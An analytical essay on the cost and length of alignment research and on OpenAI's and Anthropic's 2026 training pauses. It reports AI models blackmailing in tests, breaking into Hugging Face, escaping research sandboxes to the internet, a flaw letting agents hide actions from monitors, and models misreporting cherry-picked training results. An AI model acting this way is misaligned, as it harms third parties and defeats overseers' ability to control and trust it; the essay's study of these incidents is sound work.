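| Frontier companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI | 1.1 to 1.5 | 11 to 15 years |
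| Many researchers at MIRI and similar institutes | 2 or more, perhaps far more | 20 years or more |

On a ten-year course, Yudkowsky's minimum delay gives a ratio of 1.2. That is within the range for the frontier companies, although Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic than they are. The ratio is this low partly because he asked for only a 25 percent chance of success, but mainly because his figure is a minimum, which sets no upper limit on how long the work might take.

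If difficulty is defined as this ratio, the tax grows with it by definition, so the ratio can't be evidence that harder alignment takes longer. Difficulty could instead mean the amount of work required. A problem that needs ten times as much work might take hardly any longer if ten times as many people could share it, so whether research time grows with difficulty depends on what kind of work the extra work is.

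The proposal also suggests that finding out how hard alignment is may be easier than solving it. Researchers could turn the arguments that alignment will be hard into predictions about weaker models and test those predictions. The results would help a developer judge whether to plan for a delay of one year or thirty, though they would not shorten the search for a method.

### Why progress may cost more at higher levels

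Martin expects a longer search for reasons that do not depend on a definition. *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, the follow-up to Martin's ten-level scale, argues that the same amount of progress takes much more effort at level 7 than at level 3. At level 3, developers can see what went wrong and patch it, much as they would debug ordinary software. At level 7, the techniques are more complicated, and researchers can't yet study real examples of the failures they want to prevent. They have to work with artificial examples, such as models deliberately made deceptive, which may not resemble real failures.

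Checking a method also takes more work. Good scores on tests of truthfulness and refusal are enough to show that a method works at the lower levels, but at the higher levels a method might pass both a long, realistic simulation and an inspection of the model's internal activity and still not work.

These costs multiply if researchers have to try several methods before one works. The length of the search is then

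number of attempts × (time to develop each method + time to check it)

Five attempts that each take two months to develop and one month to check would last 15 months. If harder alignment doubled the number of attempts, the development time and the checking time, the search would take 10 × (4 + 2) = 60 months, four times as long.

Martin has no measurements of this research time. The follow-up describes it as rising exponentially, but that has no precise meaning on a scale whose levels are not a fixed distance apart. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that each level takes more work than the one below. Even that may be too optimistic at levels 8 to 10, because methods that work on weaker systems would fail on stronger ones, and years of apparent progress could prove worthless.

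A reader of the follow-up objected that AI could do much of the extra work. For example, Constitutional AI is more complicated than RLHF but need not take people much longer, because an AI supplies part of the feedback. Martin agreed that such help could change the alignment tax substantially, and that leaving it out made the original estimates unrealistic. But an AI that automates alignment research must itself be trustworthy, so the problem becomes how hard that AI is to align.

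### Leike's two cases

Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* discusses how much work such automated research would take. In one case, every generation of AI needs a fixed amount of new alignment work, and in another, a single discovery works for all later systems.

In the first case, suppose the research would cost a share s of the new model's development budget if the AI doing it paid no alignment tax. If that AI needs extra computing to make up for lost performance, at a tax rate t, the cost becomes

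s × (1 + t)

This formula gives Leike's total of 11 percent when s is 1 percent and t is 1,000 percent. He thought such a tax would be acceptable because AI researchers do not have to compete for customers. But s depends on how much work there is to do. If harder alignment raised s to 10 percent, the same t would bring the total to 110 percent, more than the cost of building the model.

The arrangement also fails if the tax compounds. Each generation's AI researcher is built using the previous generation's alignment method, so if each method takes away more ability than the last, the same research needs more compute each generation. The last column shows the case where (1 + t) doubles each generation.

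| Generation | Research cost if the tax stays at 1,000% | Research cost if the factor doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 11% | 22% |
| 3 | 11% | 44% |
| 4 | 11% | 88% |
| 5 | 11% | 176% |

A tax that looks manageable now could therefore exceed the whole development budget within a few generations. That depends more on how the tax changes from one generation to the next than on whether it starts at 100 or 1,000 percent.

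In the second case, researchers need to find only one method, which then works however capable AI becomes. If the discovery costs X, including the tax, and the world can raise Y before it is too late, the search can succeed only if Y is greater than X. If the world could raise $100 billion, it could afford a discovery that would cost $1 billion before a 1,000 percent tax and $11 billion after it. A discovery that would cost $20 billion before the tax would cost $220 billion after it, so the search would fail. Leike concluded that a performance tax of ten or even a hundred times could be acceptable as long as the original cost was far below Y.

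This condition covers only money. If the discovery takes 20 years and dangerous AI is 10 years away, more money helps only if it speeds up the research. Leike recognised that time would still matter, since society would have to slow AI down if alignment research could not keep up.

### Work that people can share and steps that must wait

Money speeds up some kinds of research far more than others. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that an average of more than 200,000 people worked on NASA and the Apollo programme between 1958 and 1972, while P versus NP has occupied the equivalent of only 55 to 110 people working full time for about 55 years.

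A workforce of 200,000 could match all past work on P versus NP in about 11 days, and could put in 60,000 person-years, the highest guess at the eventual total, in less than four months. Nobody would expect this effort to settle the question, because most of the new recruits would not know what to try. Researchers have shown that three general approaches cannot succeed, and each of those results changed what was worth trying next.

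A simple model separates the two kinds of work. If S is the time taken by steps that must follow one another, W is the work that people can divide among themselves, and n is the number of researchers, the search takes

S + W/n

With 1,000 person-years of divisible work, the results are as follows.

| Researchers | With 2 years of steps that must follow one another | With 10 years of such steps |
|---|---|---|
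| 100 | 12 years | 20 years |
| 1,000 | 3 years | 11 years |
| 10,000 | 2.1 years | 10.1 years |

If harder alignment mainly increases W, a developer or government can respond by hiring, and research time rises gradually, but if it mainly increases S, hiring soon stops helping. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* favours the first possibility, because safety in most fields comes from adding many precautions and fixing the gaps in them. But the post acknowledges that controlling something much smarter than people might require an idea, or even a whole field of knowledge, that does not exist yet, much as boiler safety depended on thermodynamics.

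Anthropic's research on blackmail combined the two kinds of work. Kutasov and colleagues describe the process, which Anthropic has since made standard. Researchers first form hypotheses about what causes a failure and test them with experiments. They then try remedies, using a test that differs from the training data. Finally, they apply the best remedy to a large training run and watch for side effects. Many people can work in parallel within each stage, but they have to find a remedy before they can apply it.

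In this case, the researchers had to decide whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour or had merely failed to prevent it. They concluded that the training had failed to prevent the behaviour, because nearly all the safety training consisted of conversations without tools and so had not taught the model how to act when working on its own. Anthropic released the first Claude 4 models in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5, which no longer failed these tests, in November. It therefore took about six months to find a method that worked, even though the failure was easy to see and reproduce.

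### Whether AI can shorten the search

AI has already increased the amount of research a company can do at once. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation now logs 3.1 workdays by AI agents for every eight hours of human labour. In June 2026, the agents were still doing less work than the people. More researchers are also running four or more agents at the same time. In the simple model, this raises n but has less effect on S. Tasks that are hard to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time as agents take over the rest.

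In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured something closer to S. They gave AI models eight open-ended research problems, including one kind of alignment task (training models to withstand adversarial prompts). The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code. Each attempt could use one GPU for up to 40 hours and had to finish within five days. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and compared the models with the best human attempt at each problem.

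Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. If an expert needed 23 hours of experiments to reach some score, Opus 5.5 would typically need about 10. Since every attempt ran one experiment at a time, this saves serial time. More GPUs would allow more experiments in each round, but not more rounds to learn from. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

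Suppose finding an alignment method takes five years, three of them spent on experiments that must be run one after another. Making those experiments 2.3 times as efficient would reduce the total to 3.3 years. This estimate assumes that alignment problems resemble the ones in the study, which came with a fast and reliable score. Alignment researchers often have no such score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts' level. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never had to work without the score.

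The models' final scores have also improved more slowly than the speed at which they reach the experts' results. The scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of the recent acceleration. A second AI classified 540 of the submitted solutions by originality and found none with an essential part that was new to the literature. Most of the better solutions combined known techniques. But the human experts' solutions contained no inventions either, so the problems may not have required any. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, point out that AI systems have also been solving long-open problems in mathematics. A lack of invention in a few days of engineering therefore does not show that AI can't produce new ideas.

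Results were worse on a test that did require an invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how the research group Epoch AI asked two models to develop a new training technique, giving each 3,000 GPU-hours. Epoch compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement after adjusting for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

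Both models then exaggerated what they had done. They repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and they disclosed this in their write-ups only in passing or not at all. Reviewers had to check every result themselves. Two newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data also fell short of it, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. The comparison covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

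*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes similar trouble on questions with no score. The researchers obtained the main questions of two unpublished papers and gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The papers' original authors rejected both answers. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, often because of poor or artificial data, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. They left more than half of their budget for running the models unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped. The original authors knew that AI had written the answers and may have preferred their own approach. Two cases are also too few to establish a failure rate.

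In alignment research, AI helps most when people have already defined the failure and how to measure it, as they had for the ten failures that Chen and colleagues gave their agents. *Alignment sofort automatisiert* notes that people's role in this work moves from designing methods to judging results. Judging results is the difficult part in the middle scenario.

Models are also weaker than people at choosing what to study. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing and an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher. The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which projects would succeed. Hall and Myers found something similar in political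 economy, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions.

### Whether a method keeps working

How often researchers have to search for a new method depends on how widely each method works. Leike's first case applies if methods stop working as models change, and his second applies if one method works for all later systems.

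Anthropic's results offer some hope of the second. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs acting well. This material did not resemble the blackmail test, but it lowered the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. AI did much of the work. In the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to match the constitution more closely, and leaving out that step raised misbehaviour from about 1 percent to 19 percent.

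The models also showed signs of narrow learning. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers to questions about what Claude thinks and questions about what "you" think, which suggests that it had not fully adopted the character in the documents. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's smaller models, and had no systematic evidence of how well the methods would work on more capable ones. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

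These findings are compatible. Training on reasons and character generalizes better than training on examples of the right action, but not well enough for a developer to assume it will work in every situation. For now, it is safer to plan for Leike's first case, in which each generation of models needs new alignment work.

If so, AI must speed up alignment research at least as much as it speeds up the rest of AI development. Suppose a capable model takes four years to build and two more to align, so a careful developer takes 1.5 times as long as a careless one. If AI makes the building four times faster and the alignment research twice as fast, each takes one year. The careful developer then takes twice as long as the careless one, even though alignment adds one year instead of two.

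The evidence suggests that such a gap is likely, because AI helps most with research whose results are easy to score. In the easy scenario, alignment research is also easy to score, and a search like Anthropic's takes months. In the middle scenario, the search takes years. More researchers and better AI can shorten it, but only up to a point, because some steps must be done in order. In the hard scenario, nobody knows what the steps are, so developers can't speed them up or promise a finish date.

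## Training pauses: from two weeks to an open-ended halt

A developer can stop training more capable models while researchers look for an alignment method that works on them. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, but neither stopped all of it.

### OpenAI's two pauses and its largest run

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August, after its models had broken into Hugging Face. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it secured its research environments, tested them with simulated attacks and expanded its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later built a more restricted way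 to run code and decided case by case which work could restart.

Training had resumed by the time of the announcement, though AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reports that much of the work on Astra was still suspended. Altman said the pause would affect later releases and not the next model, according to Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026). GPT-6 Astra went on sale 16 days later. Customers may therefore not notice the effects of a training pause until months afterwards.

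OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning stayed on hold. The company wanted to train and test smaller models first, to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

A second pause began around 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and its internal use of frontier models for 11 days. During that time, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research environments. According to the company's account, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and restarted training on 1 October.

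The September escape came about a month after OpenAI had spent two weeks securing its research environments, so the first pause had not been long enough to find every weakness. The second pause may also have been too short. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that earlier in the year the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found a different flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

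Neither The Straits Times nor The Tribune mentions the largest run in its account of the October restart, so it is unclear whether that run has begun.

### Anthropic's suspension and its postponed model

Anthropic paused some training after its own incidents in July. Its models practise tasks in simulated settings called environments, and for several weeks it kept unreleased models out of the riskier ones. It used the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around the environments. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time Anthropic disclosed the pause at the start of September. Some environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring tools.

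The suspension was probably under way in mid-August. At the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic was arguing that its most capable models required no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. They could return to their old jobs only when their team met set security criteria. The moves started in April, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), so the July incidents can't have been the original reason for them.

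On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* lists the main reasons as protecting the model's weights from theft and improving its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders.

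Only part of this delay is an alignment tax, because a company would have to protect valuable weights from theft even if alignment were easy. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October, in its filing to go public. There, Anthropic described the delay as lasting "more than a month" and gave protection against theft as the reason. It has not said how much of the time each kind of work needs.

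Other work on the model continued. Mathur reports that Anthropic was improving its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data to make the model better aligned, and was checking whether new algorithms would be safe and easy to monitor before using them in training. The postponement is separate from Anthropic's hold on general releases of finished models, which Eadicicco (2026) reported the same day in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

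| Pause in 2026 | What stopped | What continued | What had to happen before it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Preparations to release Astra | Safer research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, from August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | More evidence of alignment |
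| Anthropic, several weeks from late July | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Sales of existing models | Real-time monitoring and stronger barriers |
| OpenAI, 11 days in September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Security tests by AI agents | Repairs to the flaws those tests found |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | Work on training data and environments | Enough progress on safety and security to satisfy Anthropic |

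### What six weeks costs

One way to price a pause is to ask how far a rival could advance in the meantime. If a rival keeps to METR's trend, with time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months, then over t months its models' horizon grows by a factor of

2^(t/3.6)

Six weeks is about 1.4 months, which gives a growth factor of 1.3. The last column below shows the same growth applied to the 27 hours that the best public models have reached.

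| Length of pause | Growth in a rival's time horizon | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 1.07 times | 29 hours |
| 2 weeks | 1.09 times | 30 hours |
| 6 weeks | 1.3 times | 35 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 1 year | 10 times | 270 hours |
| 2 years | 100 times | 2,700 hours |

For Anthropic's delay, 1.3 is an upper estimate of the progress lost in six weeks, because the company continued its smaller research and could still improve its existing models. Reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability without a new pretrained model, as Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 showed. The loss could be larger if the delay lasts longer than six weeks, and "from November to January" could mean as much as three months. Moving more than 100 people off their usual work may also slow the next model after its training begins.

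Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it. Amodei puts Chinese companies 6 to 12 months behind, so the same delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over them.

A pause of a given length also loses more progress as research speeds up. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled in a year, so six weeks in late 2026 yield about as much progress as 12 weeks in late 2025. A developer would face this extra loss however hard alignment was.

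In return, 100 people working for six weeks provide about 12 person-years of safety work. That could help a lot with tasks that can be divided among many people, such as repairing the 18,000 security flaws that Anthropic says it has found and fixed in its own systems. It helps less with steps that must be done in sequence. Anthropic needed about six months to find a training method that stopped its models from resorting to blackmail, four times as long as the minimum delay.

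Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45 on the day of the announcement, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay.

### Set lengths and conditions

A developer can estimate beforehand how much a pause of set length will set it back. If a company decides to stop for six weeks and then restart whatever happens, it loses the same six weeks in the easy, middle and hard scenarios. But it may restart before it has solved the problem.

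A conditional pause ends when the developer meets a standard, such as repairing a known flaw or showing that a training method works. It offers more protection if the standard is good, but nobody can know in advance how long it will last. OpenAI's pauses seem to have been of this kind, since the company tied both to security work and gave their lengths only afterwards. They were short because engineers could find and fix the flaws.

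Anthropic's delay lasts at least six weeks, and Amodei said the company would extend it if the progress on safety and security by January was not satisfactory. Suppose the security work takes six weeks. If the alignment work takes four weeks, it adds nothing to the delay. If the alignment work takes six months, as the search for a remedy to blackmail did, training starts in late spring, and if nobody finds a method, training never starts.

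The conditions for ending a pause leave room for judgment, so a pause may end because the developer has relaxed its standard. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length of such pauses would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company. If alignment is hard to verify, the company needs more time but has less proof to show impatient investors that the wait is necessary. Yicai reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $4 billion a month. Stopping a large training run would save some of that, but the company would still have to pay for much of its staff and computing while it had no new model to sell.

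Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has paused training, or what kind of pause it has taken. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when the work is good enough. Yicai quoted some readers who suspected that a company could present a disappointing training run as a safety pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". More than 1,100 employees of four leading AI companies had already signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing development if necessary.

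### Slowing down compared with stopping

Amodei wants to slow the frontier without halting it. In the September essay, Amodei dismissed the 2023 calls for a pause because the models of that time were too weak to show the failures researchers needed to study. Current models show plenty of those failures. Amodei now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. On its own, Anthropic would need between nine and 17 six-week delays to gain that much time.

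Whether slowing down is enough depends on how much safety work each advance in capability creates. Suppose developers are G months behind on safety work. At the normal pace, each month of capability progress adds a further a months of safety work, and safety researchers complete one month's worth every month. If developers slow capability progress to a share k of its normal pace, the time they need to catch up is

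G / (1 − k × a)

If k × a is 1 or more, they never catch up. With a backlog of six months, the results are as follows.

| Safety work created by a month of normal progress (a) | Time to catch up at the normal pace | At half the pace | With a complete halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 months | 12 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 1 month | Never | 12 months | 6 months |
| 1.5 months | Never | 24 months | 6 months |
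| 2 months | Never | Never | 6 months |

Harder alignment would raise a, so a slowdown that works in the easy scenario might fail in the middle one, where only a halt would let safety catch up. It would probably also raise the backlog, so the last column would no longer stay at six months. During a halt, safety researchers would have to work without better AI assistants and could not study failures that appear only in stronger models. The formula leaves out this disadvantage. If it halved the researchers' speed, clearing the same backlog would take 12 months. In the hard scenario, nobody knows which work would help, so the backlog might never shrink.

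### Proposals for limits and halts

Amodei's proposed law would make such decisions compulsory. Developers would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would then test the model, and regulators could block its training or use. Developers could not proceed with models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. A halt would last until those improvements were good enough, so its length would depend on how hard they were to make.

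A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's proposal, which argued for limits on how much more capable than people a superintelligence may become. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the laboratories would agree on limits that change over time, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Such limits might hold even if alignment were easy. Denar.mk's *Anthropic и OpenAi повторно предупредуваат за ризиците од пребрзиот развој* quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI could exceed people's ability to control it if it went far beyond their understanding. Passing a limit would therefore depend on how well people understood the system as well as how well developers had aligned it.

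Any such limit also needs a way to measure capability. Pachocki suggested measuring how well a model predicts text. Kaplan objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. If Kaplan is right, a company could stay within the limit while its models kept getting more capable and dangerous. Hubinger also expects the worst alignment failures to come from reinforcement learning on long tasks.

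According to Axios, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner described pacing, the idea behind these proposals, as taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, with no fixed delay. By this definition, a slowdown becomes an indefinite halt if nobody can meet the standard.

Other people want to start with a halt. Sanders and Casar support a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. As worded, the ban has no end date, but it would stop applying to a system once people could reliably control it. A broader version is an indefinite pause by every country and company capable of frontier AI. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from the newsletter thezvi, asks Amodei to say whether such a pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties joined. Amodei has called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but some of the reasons given would no longer apply if everyone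 took part.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's thresholds | Training or use of models above a certain capability | Matching improvements in safety and security |
| OpenAI's limits | AI that exceeds people by more than the current limit | Adequate safeguards for the next limit |
| Ban supported by Sanders and Casar | AI too powerful for people to control | A reliable way to control it |
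| Indefinite pause by all parties | Frontier development everywhere | No stated condition |

In the easy scenario, developers might meet the conditions of the first three before a pause began, and lose no time. In the middle scenario, the pauses would last about as long as it took to find and test a method, which could be years. In the hard scenario, these pauses would not end unless somebody weakened their conditions. An indefinite pause with no stated condition would cause the same delay at first in every scenario, but governments would presumably find it easier to lift if researchers had solved alignment.

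Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic could not build AI safely is useful only if the company can tell when it can't. thezvi finds no explanation of how it would tell. This matters because the hard scenario may at first look like the easy one.

### Rivals who continue

A company that pauses alone may only hand its lead to a less careful one. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI and Meta in August. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, has since said that alignment could come to limit how fast the company scales up its models, but Meta has not said what would make it stop.

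Competition with China makes a long halt harder. If American companies stopped training today, ChinaTalk's estimates imply that Chinese companies would catch up in seven to 13.5 months. A six-week delay would leave most of the American lead intact, while a two-year halt without Chinese participation would eliminate it. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up. If so, American companies could halt for longer than these figures suggest without falling far behind.

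An agreement would remove this problem if everyone kept to it. Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause development, loosely modelled on the treaties that limited intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scientific American reports that the company considers the participation of the leading laboratories essential. But training runs are harder for inspectors to count than missiles, and David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement.

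### Benefits that arrive later

A pause also delays whatever good the next models would do. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If such cures depend on better models, a one-year halt could delay them by up to a year. The loss would be smaller if researchers could make much of the same progress with existing models, which would stay in use during a halt in training.

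Suppose safe AI would bring equal benefits every year for a century, and a catastrophe would destroy them all. A one-year pause then gives up 1 percent of the total, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 1 percentage point. People who would die during that year have a strong reason to object, because they would lose everything a cure could have given them. The calculation also assumes that the extra time reduces the risk. In the middle scenario it could do so substantially, because researchers would have a realistic chance of finding a method. In the hard scenario, a year would probably postpone the catastrophe without making it less likely once training resumed.

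### Reliability as good business

Sacks accepts that OpenAI and Anthropic may need to slow down but doubts that this would be a sacrifice. In posts quoted by Asianet Newsable after Amodei's September essay, Sacks told the companies to "go ahead", since they set the frontier and need no new law to stop advancing it. He considers it good business to give up some raw power for reliability, because the companies could face enormous legal claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack, and customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. He thinks that demanding regulation first may be an attempt to hold back competitors.

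If Sacks is right, part of the cost of these pauses is not an alignment tax, because a company concerned only with profit would have paid it too. OpenAI's work on its research environments is a good example, since its models had attacked another company and a second attack could have cost far more than two weeks of training. With its November delay, Anthropic also did what Sacks had asked for by acting before any law required it to. Amodei still wants a law because one careless developer could endanger the public even if all the others were careful.

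The commercial argument works best for faults that customers can see. A buyer will pay more for an agent that stays within its instructions, but can't reward a company for removing a hidden motive that no test has revealed. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would also fall on people outside the company, and no company could fully compensate them. Self-interest can therefore justify a pause of a few weeks to repair a known fault, but gives a company much less reason to accept an open-ended halt over a danger that nobody has yet demonstrated.
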